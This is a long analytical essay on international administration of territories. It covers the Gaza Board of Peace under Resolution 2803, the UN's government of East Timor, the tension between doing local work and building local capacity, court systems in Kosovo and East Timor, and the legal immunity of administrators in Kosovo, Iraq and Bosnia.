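The US representative's main argument was that "a vote against this resolution is a vote to return to war", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). He added that without a legal framework, governments would not send troops and lenders would not pay for reconstruction. He described the Board as coordinating money from a trust fund backed by the World Bank, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2025). Algeria supported the text because Arab and Muslim governments had endorsed it and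 the force could make a full Israeli withdrawal possible. Panama's representative said that "the perfect is the enemy of the good", a view that the United Nations summary describes as widely shared that day.

China objected that the text was vague about the structure, membership and terms of reference of both the Board and the force, and that it gave the UN no effective role. Russia argued that a force with orders to disarm Hamas could become a party to the conflict. Some governments that voted in favour also had serious complaints. Guyana did not want the Palestinian Authority's role to depend on conditions that nobody could measure. Sierra Leone said that the Palestinian right to statehood does not depend on completing a reform programme. An Israeli legal commentary, *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, is more favourable to the project but also finds the framework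 ambiguous about authority and accountability.

### The Board's first year

The Palestinian committee was formed in January 2026, with fifteen members under Ali Shaath. Six months later it was still outside Gaza, reportedly because of Israeli obstruction (Xinhua, *Palestinian technocratic committee says ready to govern Gaza*, 2026). By then the Board had presented a roadmap covering disarmament, Israeli withdrawal, reconstruction and deployment of the force, and Palestinian factions had responded to it in Cairo. On 6 July Hamas dissolved its own governing committee in Gaza but left technical staff in place to avoid a gap in services. Shaath said his committee was ready but needed resources, a single law and a single armed force under its authority.

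On 30 July the factions agreed to disarm permanently under a verification process and to give civilian and security authority to the technocrats. *Board of Peace Chief Blasts Israel For Ignoring Gaza Truce* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "HISTORIC". The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejected the plan on 9 August. The next day Nickolay Mladenov, a former UN envoy whom the Board had made its high representative for Gaza, defended the plan in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gaza Plan Rejected by Netanyahu ‘is the Only Way Forward’* (2026). *Gaza ceasefire heading for 'point of no return'* (Massoud, 2026) reports that later that month he warned that a collapse of the truce would be catastrophic.

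By November, the wider plan had "effectively stalled" (Cornwell, 2026, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*), although the ceasefire had stopped the major fighting. In its second report to the Council, the Board blamed both sides. Israel was still striking Gaza and restricting supplies, and Hamas was still militarily active. Lee and Amiri (2026), in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*, report that Israel had neither let the technocrats in nor approved the training and deployment of Palestinian police, which held up the international force.

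The vagueness that China complained about has so far mattered less than the Board's dependence on Israel. Israel controls access to Gaza, and the Council gave the Board no means of making it grant access. The Board has had a legal title for a year without being able to govern, whereas South Africa governed South West Africa for more than twenty years after losing its legal title.

In late November the Board threatened to return oversight of Gaza to the UN, and a source close to it accused Israel's government of preserving Hamas's rule, according to i24NEWS's *Board of Peace threatens to return Gaza oversight to UN* (2026). An Israeli official and two other unnamed sources said Mladenov had warned Netanyahu in a message that the Board might withdraw, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mladenov Presses Netanyahu to Honor Gaza Commitments* (2026). The resolution provides no procedure for withdrawal,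 but an administrator can always stop governing, as Britain did in Palestine.

The threat, or American pressure alongside it, seems to have had some effect. Israel signed an agreement on the legal status of the international force on 29 November. Israelinfo's *Младенов доложил СБ ООН о «прогрессе» с Израилем* reports that Israel's cabinet met the Trump administration's minimum demands. Mladenov told the Council the next day that the agreement opened the way for a first deployment but gave no date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. He added that nobody had yet tested the July promises in practice. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, pointed out that Hamas was still armed four months after agreeing to disarm. The Board then had thirteen months of its mandate left.

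## Full power in one office: the UN in East Timor

The Security Council gave UNTAET the clearest and widest powers of the four main administrations, and one man, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, exercised them. He had worked for the UN since 1969, mostly with refugees, and had run UNMIK for a few weeks before Kouchner arrived. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999) let him appoint or remove anyone in East Timor's civil administration, including judges. His regulations stayed in force until he repealed them or the institutions of an independent East Timor replaced them. He kept Indonesian law where it met human rights standards, but struck out six statutes, including the law against subversion, and abolished the death penalty.

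A commission of three Timorese and two foreign experts recommended judges and prosecutors, but another UNTAET regulation let Vieira de Mello reject its candidates on grounds related to his mandate. From February 2000 the troops also came under him, whereas NATO commanded the soldiers in Kosovo. In *UN Operation in East Timor*, he called the arrangement "a truly integrated UN operation". The American journalist James Traub noticed that Vieira de Mello worked from the former Indonesian governor's office.

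### The "empty shell"

UN officials justified this concentration of power by pointing to the state of the territory. Strohmeyer, UNTAET's first legal adviser, recalls in *Collapse and Reconstruction of a Judicial System* that militias had burned or looted most of the court buildings and that the law books and case files were gone. He estimated that fewer than ten lawyers remained. Officials who had served in Kosovo brought with them a name for a territory in this condition, the "empty shell".

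*The “Empty-Shell” Approach* (Lemay-Hebert 2011) describes how UN planners who knew little about East Timor adapted the Kosovo mission's design, and how some of their colleagues joked about a "delete Kosovo, insert East Timor" resolution. Lakhdar Brahimi, a senior UN diplomat, declined to lead either mission, saying he knew nothing about the two places except that they were not the same. Astri Suhrke's *Peacekeepers as nation-builders* (2001) traces the problem to the UN's ordinary peacekeeping procedures, which required no local expertise and provided no initial structures for local participation.

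More of East Timor's civil service remained than it first appeared. Lemay-Hebert cites a World Bank assessment from late 1999 that only 20–25% of civil servants had left. The losses were worst at the top, because Indonesians had held most of the senior posts. Traub (2000) reports in *Inventing East Timor* that the police clerks had been Timorese and their officers Indonesian. Strohmeyer eventually traced about 70 Timorese law graduates, though none had been able to practise under Indonesian rule. Many Timorese therefore had some experience of public work, but very few had management experience.

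The Timorese also had a political organisation, the National Council of Timorese Resistance (CNRT), a coalition of pro-independence groups under the former guerrilla leader Xanana Gusmão. It began holding village elections in October 1999 and soon had representatives at every level. Lemay-Hebert quotes leaked UNTAET reports from two districts. In one district, the CNRT was distributing food because aid agencies could not organise it. In the other, UNTAET staff found the CNRT popular and efficient. Both reports recommended that UNTAET take over the work, one of them so that people would see UNTAET as the authority. The UN Development Programme had warned in 1999 that the Timorese would not have endless patience with another class of foreign administrators, the fourth in sixty years.

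### From an advisory council to independence

Vieira de Mello gave the Timorese a larger part in government in several steps, but he kept the last word until independence.

| Date | Body | Who chose the members | What the administrator kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | National Consultative Council: 11 Timorese, 4 from UNTAET | The administrator, after consultation | The chair and all decisions |
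| July 2000 | Cabinet: 4 Timorese, 4 foreigners | The administrator, after consultation | The chair and a veto on every decision |
| July 2000 | National Council: 33 Timorese, later 36 | The administrator, after consultation | A veto on every draft law |
| September 2001 | Constituent Assembly: 88 Timorese | Voters | Control over which draft laws it considered, and final approval of them |
| September 2001 | Council of Ministers: all Timorese | The administrator, after consulting elected representatives | A veto on every decision |
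| 20 May 2002 | Independent state institutions | Voters, directly or indirectly | Nothing |

In the UN Security Council debate on UNTAET's mandate, Portugal urged "constant coordination" with the leaders who would one day have to rule the country. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/2* (1999) gave the CNRT seven of the fifteen seats on a new consultative council, other political groups three and the Catholic Church one. Members tried to reach consensus, and if they failed, Vieira de Mello decided.

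Timorese leaders soon lost faith in it. "We were there to put our rubber stamp on Sergio's regulations," Gusmão said later. José Ramos-Horta, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign abroad, refused to join. He said that after so long without power outside East Timor, he did not want to be powerless inside it. Even Peter Galbraith, the American who ran UNTAET's political affairs, said the Timorese felt they had little choice but to ratify what the UN gave them.

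By March 2000 some members of the CNRT were calling for civil disobedience. In May Ramos-Horta asked Kofi Annan to set a date for the UN's departure and to replace all its district administrators with Timorese by August. Vieira de Mello sent half a dozen trusted staff away for two days to redesign the mission. They proposed governing jointly with the Timorese, and he adopted the idea despite some resistance from UN headquarters.

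UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/23* (2000) created a cabinet whose decisions had no effect without the approval of the Transitional Administrator, Sergio Vieira de Mello. Vieira de Mello (2000), in *SRSG's speech/ Radio UNTAET interview on new Cabinet*, called the cabinet proof that the UN was sharing executive authority. Timorese members took internal administration, infrastructure, economic affairs and social affairs. Foreigners kept police, justice, finance and political affairs, so they still controlled the money and law enforcement.

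The new National Council was entirely Timorese and, unlike its predecessor, could draft laws. Under UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/24* (2000), a draft became law only if the administrator found it consistent with his mandate "in his sole discretion". He told colleagues that the UN had been a "punching bag" and would now share the criticism with the Timorese. They had reason to be wary, since they would take the blame for decisions he could still overrule. In December the Timorese cabinet members threatened to resign, complaining in a letter that they were "caricatures of ministers in a government of a banana republic".

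That same month the CNRT proposed a faster political timetable leading to an elected assembly that would write a constitution, according to the East Timor Law Journal (2012). In January 2001 the Security Council asked UNTAET to keep delegating authority. UNTAET issued *Regulation No. 2001/2* (2001) in March, and the Timorese elected the assembly on 30 August. Fretilin, the party that had led the early resistance to Indonesia, won 55 of the 88 seats.

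The assembly could adopt a constitution with sixty votes, and the regulation gave Vieira de Mello no veto over the text. For ordinary laws, it could consider only drafts he referred to it, whereas the appointed National Council had been able to initiate its own. Fretilin's Mari Alkatiri became chief minister of an all-Timorese government, but UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2001/28* (2001) preserved the administrator's veto over the government's decisions and barred ministers from making agreements with foreign states. When Vieira de Mello joked to the National Council shortly before the vote, "You won't be getting rid of me that easily," nobody laughed, according to a reporter cited by Lemay-Hebert.

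**Independence.** In November 2001 the assembly endorsed 20 May 2002 as the date for the transfer of sovereignty, with 68 votes in favour (UNTAET, *Constituent Assembly chooses presidential election date*, 2001). The draft constitution of January 2002 would turn the assembly into the national parliament (excerpts published by APSN, a regional solidarity network, 2002). The assembly adopted the constitution in March, about three months later than planned. Vieira de Mello then proposed that the assembly continue its legislative work until independence (UNTAET, *Assembly extends legislative powers, calls recess*, 2002). Gusmão won the presidency in April with 82.7% of the vote. Vieira de Mello left in May and died the following year when a bomb destroyed the UN's headquarters in Baghdad.

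### Despotism, and the case for it

Vieira de Mello described his job as "benevolent despotism". The American lawyer Joel Beauvais used the phrase as the title of a critical article in 2001. He argued that UNTAET's task of governing the territory immediately conflicted with its task of preparing the Timorese to govern it. Governing immediately favors quick decisions by experienced foreigners, but preparing the Timorese requires those foreigners to let less experienced people decide and sometimes make mistakes.

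Jarat Chopra ran UNTAET's office for district administration until he resigned in March 2000, four months into a two-year appointment. In a critical article that year, *The UN's Kingdom of East Timor*, he likened the UN's position to that of "a pre-constitutional monarch in a sovereign kingdom". Willner-Reid (2006), in *Post-Colonial Governments of Leading Strings*, applies the comparison to Kosovo and Bosnia as well.

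Chopra's main complaint was about the districts. In *The UN and East Timor*, Chopra (2001) writes that the mission was supposed to give political authority to district administrators, who would pass it to local people as soon as possible. By his count, UNTAET had 174 professional staff in Dili in January 2000 and 17 for all thirteen districts. He accused senior officials of keeping new arrivals in the capital to strengthen their own circle. Riley (2000), in *Selfish bureaucrats ruining East Timor, says ex-UN planner*, quotes him saying their conduct "borders on criminal negligence". In *Building State Failure in East Timor*, Chopra (2002) added that a government without separation of powers or room for peaceful opposition had set a poor example for a future democracy.

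Chopra had lost a dispute over his own department, which is a reason to discount his harsher language. But his complaints are hard to dismiss as a personal grievance, because other officials complained too. Thirteen district administrators signed a protest against "autocratic decision-making", and later in the year the deputy head of the political department offered to resign because UNTAET was treating Timorese institutions as secondary.

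UNTAET's defenders can reply that in 1999 there was no elected body to hand power to. The CNRT had a good claim to speak for the large majority who had voted against staying in Indonesia, but the minority had reason to fear it. More than 200,000 people had fled or been driven into Indonesian West Timor, so a fair national election would have been difficult in the first months. After the 2001 election one party held nearly two-thirds of the seats, and an outside veto gave its opponents some protection. UNTAET also used its authority to help East Timor negotiate with Australia, and in July 2001 Galbraith and Alkatiri secured 90% of the revenue from a shared oil and gas area in the Timor Sea. The mission gave up power 31 months after the Security Council created it.

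This is a good defence of keeping some final authority in 1999, but a weaker one of how UNTAET used it. The CNRT was already holding village elections, so UNTAET could have handed district and village government to the Timorese much earlier. Vieira de Mello nearly conceded this in 2001, when he advised future missions to delegate as soon as possible while retaining ultimate authority. The veto also did little to check Fretilin. UNTAET's own election rules allowed the assembly elected to draft a constitution to become the parliament, which kept Fretilin in power without another parliamentary election until 2007.

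### The breakdown of 2006

After independence, a smaller UN mission kept control of the police until May 2004, and the last peacekeepers left a year later. In early 2006 several hundred soldiers from the western districts left their barracks, complaining that eastern officers discriminated against them. In March the army's commander dismissed almost 600, more than a third of the force. A protest in Dili turned violent in late April, and a month later soldiers, police and armed civilians were fighting in the capital. On 25 May soldiers shot dead eight unarmed police officers who were leaving their headquarters under UN escort.

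The government asked for foreign troops, and Australia led the force that came. By mid-June more than 100,000 people had fled Dili (Cunliffe 2006, *East Timor*). Alkatiri resigned that month. In August the Security Council created a new mission, UNMIT, with up to 1,608 police, who took over law enforcement. In February 2008 rebels shot and almost killed Ramos-Horta, by then president. UNMIT returned policing to the Timorese, district by district, between 2009 and 2011, and left on 31 December 2012.

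East Timor's army and police were both set up under UNTAET. The mixed cabinet approved the draft law for an army in January 2001, according to UNTAET's *Cabinet approves regulations on defence force and the registration of political parties* (2001). UN News' *East Timor* (2001) reports that the cabinet endorsed the law for a police service in April. UNTAET let the commanders of the old guerrilla army choose the first soldiers. They took about 650 of some 1,900 fighters, favouring men loyal to Gusmão, many of them from the east. Some of those left out gathered around Rogério Lobato, a Fretilin politician. The UN recruited the police quickly. Its recruits included several hundred officers who had served Indonesia, and the veterans resented them.

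Timorese politicians then made matters worse. Lobato became interior minister and built up police units armed with automatic weapons, while Gusmão's former comrades ran the army. During the crisis Lobato gave guns to civilians, and a court later convicted him for it. A labour dispute in the army could therefore become an armed contest between political factions.

### Timor-Leste since 2012

The country has had no comparable breakdown since the UN left. Several governments have lost elections and given up power peacefully, and Timor-Leste joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in October 2025. In September 2025, student protests over new cars and lifetime pensions for members of parliament made politicians back down, and the army stayed off the streets.

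The economy is in worse shape. Nearly half of young children are stunted by poor nutrition, and most government spending depends on a fund of oil and gas money. The main field stopped producing in 2025, and at the current rate of spending the fund could run out in the 2030s.

### Did the UN leave too early?

In *Trappings of state*, Polman (2006) thought the violence of 2006 was unsurprising because UN forces had left. The timing supports her, since the army began to split within a year of the last peacekeepers' departure. The calm after UNMIT's longer stay also seems to support her, but oil revenue had risen sharply in the meantime. In 2008 the government paid each of the dismissed soldiers about $8,000 and gave displaced families money to rebuild. UNMIT's police and the payments arrived in the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the calm.

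Lemay-Hebert blames the way outsiders built the state, with little Timorese participation. That explanation fits the police better than the army. UNTAET gave Timorese commanders more freedom over army recruitment than it gave Timorese ministers over almost anything else, and the commanders used it to build a force that belonged to one faction. The UN's mistake with the army was to let an unelected group choose the soldiers before any civilian institution could supervise them.

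On balance, the fault lay mainly in the institutions UNTAET built and in what Timorese leaders later did with them. Resentment over army recruitment began in 2001, while UNTAET still had full power, and two further years of UN control over the police did not end the rivalry between the police and the army. Another year of UNTAET would probably have changed little unless it had also reconsidered who should serve in the two forces. The withdrawal of peacekeepers in 2005 contributed more narrowly, by leaving Dili without a neutral force strong enough to stop the fighting when it began.

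## Doing the work of government versus building the ability to do it

Timorese courts, like the army and police, were in trouble after independence. By January 2005 the UN had spent five years on them. Lemay-Hebert reports that all 22 Timorese judges failed the evaluation at the end of their probation that month, which left four foreigners as the only qualified judges.

International administrations promise capacity building, which means improving the ability of local people and institutions to govern. But much of their daily work is capacity substitution, in which outsiders do the work of government themselves, and this tends to undermine capacity building.

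### Why outsiders keep doing the work

Suppose a foreign customs officer can process forty shipments a day, while a local trainee can process ten and makes mistakes. The port is congested and the treasury is empty. Their manager has to report this month's revenue to donors, so she gives the officer the shipments and the trainee the filing. Revenue rises. A year later the officer's contract ends, the trainee still cannot do the officer's job, and the manager asks for another foreigner. All three have acted sensibly, but the office depends on outsiders as much as it did at the start.

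UN procedures encouraged such choices in East Timor. In *Peacekeepers as nation-builders*, Suhrke criticised the UN's peacekeeping routines, which set a short timescale and made no provision for building local capacity. She concluded that the UN should run peacekeeping and government as separate missions.

Language made learning on the job harder. In both Kosovo and East Timor, the English text of a UN regulation prevailed over any translation. *No entry without strategy* (Bull 2008) reports that Timorese police cadets had three months of training, with too few interpreters. Once on patrol, they often could not ask their UN mentors questions. The mentors also taught different methods, because they came from many national police forces.

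The style of the new laws was also unfamiliar. Judges in both territories had to disregard any existing law that conflicted with international human rights standards. Strohmeyer, who advised both missions, gives the example of a rule that allowed twenty days' detention without a hearing. A judge could easily see that the rule broke international standards, but could not easily tell what limit to apply instead.

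### Staff, pay and spending

La'o Hamutuk, a research group in Dili, examined UNTAET's budget for the year from July 2000. The budget provided for about 1,200 international staff at an average of $7,800 a month, including allowances, and about 2,000 local staff at $240 a month. The whole mission cost $563 million. The Timorese government that UNTAET was supposed to be building had about $60 million a year.

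Pay depended more on nationality than on skill. Tempo's *The Disparity Between UNTAET and E.Timorese* describes two brothers. One, a university dropout with a Portuguese passport, earned $4,000 a month. The other was better educated but had an East Timorese passport, and he earned $340.

*Economic Impact of Peacekeeping* (Carnahan, Durch and Gilmore, 2006), which the UN's own peacekeeping department commissioned, contains the fullest comparison of the two missions. The table gives its figures. Staff numbers exclude police and soldiers, and pay is monthly.

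| | UNTAET (East Timor) | UNMIK (Kosovo) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian staff, 2001–02 | 2,963 | 4,925 |
| Local people among them | 1,656 (56%) | 3,533 (72%) |
| Mission spending, 2001–02 | $528 million | $360 million |
| Share that reached the local economy | 5% | 27% |
| UN pay for a mid-level local employee | $210 (2001) | €790 (2004) |
| Government pay for similar work | $123 | €145 |
| Pay of a very senior official | $360 (head of a ministry) | €667 (chief justice) |

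A mid-level UN assistant in Kosovo earned more than the chief justice. Since 1949, the UN's rule on local pay has been to match the best employers in the area. That makes sense in a city with plenty of skilled workers, but in a territory that has just lost many of its professionals, it lets the mission outbid the government for those who remain.

The two missions handled the problem differently, and neither solved it. In East Timor, UN pay pushed up the government's pay scale. The lowest government wage, $85 a month, became the minimum for the whole economy, about twice the minimum in a neighbouring Indonesian province. In Kosovo, UNMIK's finance officials based government pay on that of nearby countries. This kept the budget affordable, but Kosovars doing similar jobs side by side earned very different salaries. Carnahan and colleagues calculate that a 50% rise in local wages would add less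 than 1% to most missions' costs but about 20% to many governments' budgets, so the UN had little financial reason to hold wages down.

Nobody counted how many officials left government for the UN, so the evidence is mostly interviews and anecdotes, such as the university graduates whom Carnahan and colleagues met working as mission drivers. A small UNMIK survey of former employees is more telling, because most of those who had found work were at another international agency. The researchers also saw little sign that people trained by the missions later moved into public service. Few people were involved, but skilled people were scarce, and the study suggests that fewer than a hundred able officials can be enough to reform a weak bureaucracy.

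The 5% figure for East Timor shows that UNTAET's large budget was a poor measure of what the Timorese received. Most of the money paid for foreign troops, foreign salaries, aircraft and imported equipment, and the local economy was too small to supply much of what the mission needed. The figure does not by itself show that the mission did poorly, since a mission can keep the peace well without spending much locally.

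Some foreigners stayed in government posts after the handover. When East Timor became independent in May 2002, its administration was meant to employ about 11,000 people. The Security Council authorised up to 100 foreign civilians to fill core functions, in the posts that the government most needed to keep filled.

### Two court systems

The UN missions in Kosovo and East Timor both began with local judges. Strohmeyer explains that soldiers were already holding suspects, and somebody had to review the detentions. The UN could not quickly find enough foreign lawyers who spoke English and knew the civil-law tradition of both territories. Foreign judges would need translators for every file and hearing, and would leave a gap when the money for them ran out. People who had just escaped Serbian or Indonesian rule also expected judges of their own.

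**East Timor.** More than sixty law graduates applied, and Vieira de Mello swore in the first eight judges and two prosecutors in January 2000. A few applicants had worked in law firms or for human rights groups, but none had been a judge or prosecutor. They took compulsory week-long courses. UNTAET planned to give each of them an experienced foreign mentor but could not recruit enough. Foreign judges sat alongside Timorese ones only on special panels for the gravest crimes, mainly those committed in 1999.

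In the Dili court's first substantive case, lawyers for a former guerrilla accused of murder argued that his detention was unlawful. The day before the hearing, UNTAET issued a regulation that retroactively extended the limit on detention. The judge refused to apply it and released the defendant. Bull treats the refusal as indiscipline, although she also blames UNTAET's handling of the judges. The refusal also showed the kind of independence that UNTAET wanted to teach.

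The courts' later record is harder to defend. In November 2003, 70 of the 242 inmates of the country's largest prison were held on expired detention orders. The judges failed their evaluation in 2005 and went back into training while foreigners heard cases. Most of them had studied in Indonesian, but the new state was writing its laws in Portuguese. Foreign judges were still sitting in 2014, when the government abruptly ended their contracts.

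**Kosovo.** More of the lawyers in Kosovo had experience, though Serbia had excluded most Albanians from the courts for a decade. Only 30 of the previous 756 judges and prosecutors had been Kosovo Albanians. UNMIK appointed nine judges and prosecutors within weeks of arriving, and by mid-July 1999 they had held hearings for 249 detainees.

The larger judiciary that followed was overwhelmingly Albanian. Day describes in *No Exit Without Judiciary* how prosecutors sought the release of Albanian fighters while keeping Serbs in detention for the same crimes. Some officials were biased, some gave in to pressure from their communities, and some had received threats. All seven Serbs whom Kouchner had appointed by September 1999 eventually resigned.

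In February 2000 judges in the divided town of Mitrovica released several Albanians who had hijacked an ambulance, despite eyewitness evidence. UNMIK then brought international judges and prosecutors to Mitrovica, and extended the scheme to all of Kosovo in May after Serb and other minority detainees went on hunger strike. But the foreign judges were a minority on each panel, and their Kosovar colleagues outvoted them. In December UNMIK allowed panels with an international majority. Some local judges refused to sit on these, and the change took control of the most important criminal cases away from local judges. International judges continued to hear sensitive cases until 2018, serving under an EU mission from 2008.

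There were good reasons to use international judges in Kosovo. More practice would not have protected local judges from threats, and Serb defendants could not wait for a new generation of judges. But Kosovar judges missed out on experience of the hardest trials as a result. East Timor's judges had plenty of cases but little supervision, which shows that giving local people the work is not enough to build capacity.

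### An illustration in numbers

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how substitution can keep a territory dependent. Let *L* be local ability to govern, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Let *a* be the share of the work that outsiders do. Each year:

new *L* = *L* + 0.2(1 − *a*)(1 − *L*) − 0.05*aL*

The first added term represents learning by doing, which grows with the share of the work that local people do and shrinks as they have less left to learn. The subtracted term represents skill lost through lack of use.

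Both examples here start with *L* = 0.3. If outsiders do 90% of the work, learning adds 0.014 in the first year and disuse removes 0.0135, so ability hardly changes, and it slowly levels off at about 0.31. If outsiders do 40%, ability passes 0.7 in the ninth year and approaches 0.86. If outsiders do a fixed share *a* of the work, ability settles at 4(1 − *a*)/(4 − 3*a*).

In this model, if outsiders do 90% of the work for three years and 40% after that, ability passes 0.7 in the twelfth year. A short period of heavy substitution delays progress by about as long as it lasts.

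The model leaves out most of what makes the choice difficult. It does not account for how badly services may run while inexperienced people do most of the work, which could lead to unpaid salaries or a return to violence. Outsiders in the model never teach, although good mentors could speed up learning. The model also omits pay and reduces ability to a single number, so it cannot represent a skilled judge who is afraid to convict.

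### The "empty shell" critique

An administrator who wrongly assumes that no local ability is left can destroy some of what exists. If ability actually starts at 0.6 and outsiders take on 90% of the work, ability falls to about 0.55 in three years and 0.46 in ten.

This is close to Lemay-Hebert's objection to the "empty shell" idea. He argues that the idea led UN officials in both territories to overlook surviving institutions and to work with a few chosen leaders instead of the wider population. People who had no say turned against the missions and expressed their anger outside official channels.

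Kosovo Albanians had run their own schools and clinics for most of the 1990s after losing their places in the Serbian system, yet a later UN document said that they "lacked sufficient expertise in modern government". In East Timor, UNTAET gave all judicial authority to the new courts and took more than a year to officially acknowledge that village chiefs and elders were still settling most disputes. In a 2003 survey, 84% of respondents found local justice easier to understand than the courts, and 75% thought it faster and more efficient.

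The UN Development Programme warned in 1999 that Timorese patience would run out. It also wrote that UNTAET's main objective should be "to make itself redundant as soon as possible", and it expected advanced systems to break down without foreign money and skills. Suhrke says nobody considered its report.

The critique is weaker where surviving institutions were unjust or partisan. Bull reports that Timorese community leaders, police and court officials pressed victims of domestic violence to settle outside the courts. In Kosovo, the Kosovo Liberation Army set up its own local administrations and urged Serbs to leave. Recognising existing institutions can therefore mean accepting the authority of whoever took power first. Lemay-Hebert accepts that local systems do not solve every problem. His case is more convincing for schools, clinics and food distribution than for courts and police, where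 minorities needed protection.

### Capability traps

Many governments stay weak through decades of foreign help, a condition the development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews call a capability trap. They argue that these governments copy the visible features of well-run states, such as laws, ministries and organisation charts, because donors reward those features. This copying, which they call isomorphic mimicry, brings in money and legitimacy even if a new ministry does very little.

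They also describe "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a weak organisation tasks that would strain a strong one, and it collapses or only appears to do the work. East Timor's first courts fit this description well. At the swearing-in, Vieira de Mello handed each new judge a black robe. The judges then had to reconcile Indonesian codes with human rights treaties that few of them had applied before.

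Pritchett and his co-authors estimated in 2013 that Haiti or Liberia would need many decades to reach even India's level of state capability. The estimate projects past trends forward from rough indices, so the exact length means little, but UNTAET's 31 months look very short by comparison. They recommend starting with a problem that local officials themselves want to solve, letting them try several solutions, and keeping whatever works. Outsiders would then have to give up control over the design of reforms as well as do less of the work. This approach is easier to follow for a vaccination programme than for a new police force, because failed experiments in policing can kill people.

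### Police, power and pay first

Defenders of substitution reply that people need safety, electricity and wages before training can help them much. Strohmeyer describes many problems that training would have done little to solve. Dili's first judges worked in smoke-blackened rooms without electricity or running water, and Kosovo's brought their own typewriters. UN police in East Timor sometimes had to free people suspected of serious crimes because they had no cells. Kosovo had 172 reported murders in the first eight months of 2000.

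He recommended that peacekeeping forces bring units of military lawyers who could arrest, detain, prosecute and hold initial hearings from the first days. The lawyers would all have to come from one country and apply either its laws or, preferably, a ready-made set of interim rules. This is a very pure form of substitution, but he wanted it to have a clearly defined time limit.

The economic evidence also partly supports the reply. Carnahan and colleagues consider peace itself a mission's largest contribution to an economy, and they found that mission spending caused little general inflation. Beber and colleagues (2019) found higher growth where the UN had sent peacekeepers than where it had not. But they also found that growth fell rapidly when missions closed, so some of the wages that missions bring are lost when they close.

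The reply is persuasive about the first months and about tasks that cannot wait, but it does not justify taking food distribution away from the CNRT. The UN could also get people paid quickly without paying them directly at its own rates. Carnahan and colleagues recommended hiring local firms for work such as cleaning and security, at wages close to local market rates. More people would have jobs, and the government would have less trouble keeping its own staff.

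## Immunity from the law of the governed territory

The foreigners who governed Kosovo, East Timor and Iraq were largely exempt from the courts of those territories. Their immunity was modelled on that of diplomats. An ambassador lives under a foreign government that could use its police and judges to harass her, so that government agrees not to arrest or prosecute her. If she commits a crime, it can expel her, and her own country can put her on trial. The inhabitants lose little from her immunity, because she cannot evict them, imprison them or set their taxes.

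An administrator can do all of those things. When the immune body is itself the government, it has no separate host government to fear, and immunity mainly stops the inhabitants from suing their rulers. National governments used to have similar immunity. The US Congress gave up much of it in 1946 and the British Parliament in 1947, letting people sue the state when its employees injured them through negligence. Kosovo's inhabitants had no legislature that could limit UNMIK's immunity in the same way.

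### Kosovo: Regulation 2000/47

Kouchner signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/47* (2000) in August of that year. It barred all legal proceedings against UNMIK and KFOR, the NATO-led force, and against their property and funds. Kouchner, his deputies and the police commissioner were immune from Kosovo's courts for anything they did in the territory, even privately, and he could extend this immunity to other senior officials. Other UNMIK staff, including Kosovars, were immune for their official acts, and the local police could not arrest them. KFOR's foreign soldiers were subject only to their own countries' courts.

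The regulation overrode any conflicting law and applied retroactively from 10 June 1999. The immunity continues after a person leaves the job or the mission closes. Much of this repeated a 1946 treaty on the UN's privileges. But UN missions normally work in countries with their own governments, whereas in Kosovo the mission was the government, and its head wrote the terms of his own immunity.

There were two safeguards, but both left the decision to the organisation that the complaint was about. The UN Secretary-General had "the right and the duty" to waive a staff member's immunity if it would impede justice, but only if he thought a waiver would not harm UNMIK's interests. UNMIK and KFOR were to set up commissions to settle claims for death, injury and damaged property, except where the harm came from "operational necessity".

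In February 2007 Romanian officers in the UN police fired rubber bullets at a demonstration in Pristina and killed two men. The officers went home within weeks, and no court ever tried anyone for the deaths.

UNMIK's human rights rules required everyone in public office in Kosovo to observe international standards, but *Reviewing Governmental Acts of the United Nations in Kosovo* (2007) notes that they did not expressly bind the Special Representative.

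### Iraq: Order 17 and its revision

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) issued Order 17 in June 2003. The order started from the accepted rule of international law that an occupying army is not subject to the courts of the territory it occupies. It gave the coalition's foreign staff and soldiers full immunity from Iraqi courts, and foreign contractors immunity for acts under their contracts. The immunity covered only what they did while the CPA held power.

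That limit became a problem as the handover approached, because the troops and contractors were staying. Normally the United States would have negotiated an agreement with the host government, but Iraq's interim constitution prevented the incoming government from concluding one. According to a Coalition Provisional Authority cable, *Amendment of CPA Order No. 17* (2004), Bremer told the incoming prime minister, Ayad Allawi, on 10 June 2004 that the immunities had to continue after the handover, and asked whether he would prefer a long, detailed order or a short, general one. Allawi wanted to see both. Bremer showed him samples after Allawi promised not to pass them to his officials, and four days after the first meeting Allawi chose the long one.

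The revised order came out on 27 June, a day before the CPA dissolved. SWP (2004), a German foreign policy institute, noted how late the decision on immunity came. The order kept the distinction between staff and contractors, but let a contractor's home government certify that he had been acting under his contract, and Iraqi courts had to accept the certificate as conclusive (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2004). Only the home government could waive immunity, and only in writing. The order would last until the last foreign troops left, unless Iraqi legislators repealed it first. Consulting Allawi gave the arrangement some Iraqi consent, though he held no elected office and could not refuse the troops.

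In September 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Iraq could not prosecute them. A later agreement with the United States gave Iraqi courts jurisdiction, from January 2009, over contractors working for American forces. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in December 2020.

### The High Representative and Bosnian courts

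In 1995, the signatories of Annex 10 gave the High Representative in Bosnia diplomatic immunity, which was much better suited to a mediator than to the holder of the Bonn powers.

Bosnia's Constitutional Court found a partial way around this immunity in 2000, when members of parliament challenged a law the High Representative had imposed to create a border police. The court reasoned that he had acted in place of the Bosnian parliament, so the law was Bosnian and could be reviewed like any other. It upheld the law, but established that it could strike down imposed laws without claiming any authority over the High Representative himself.

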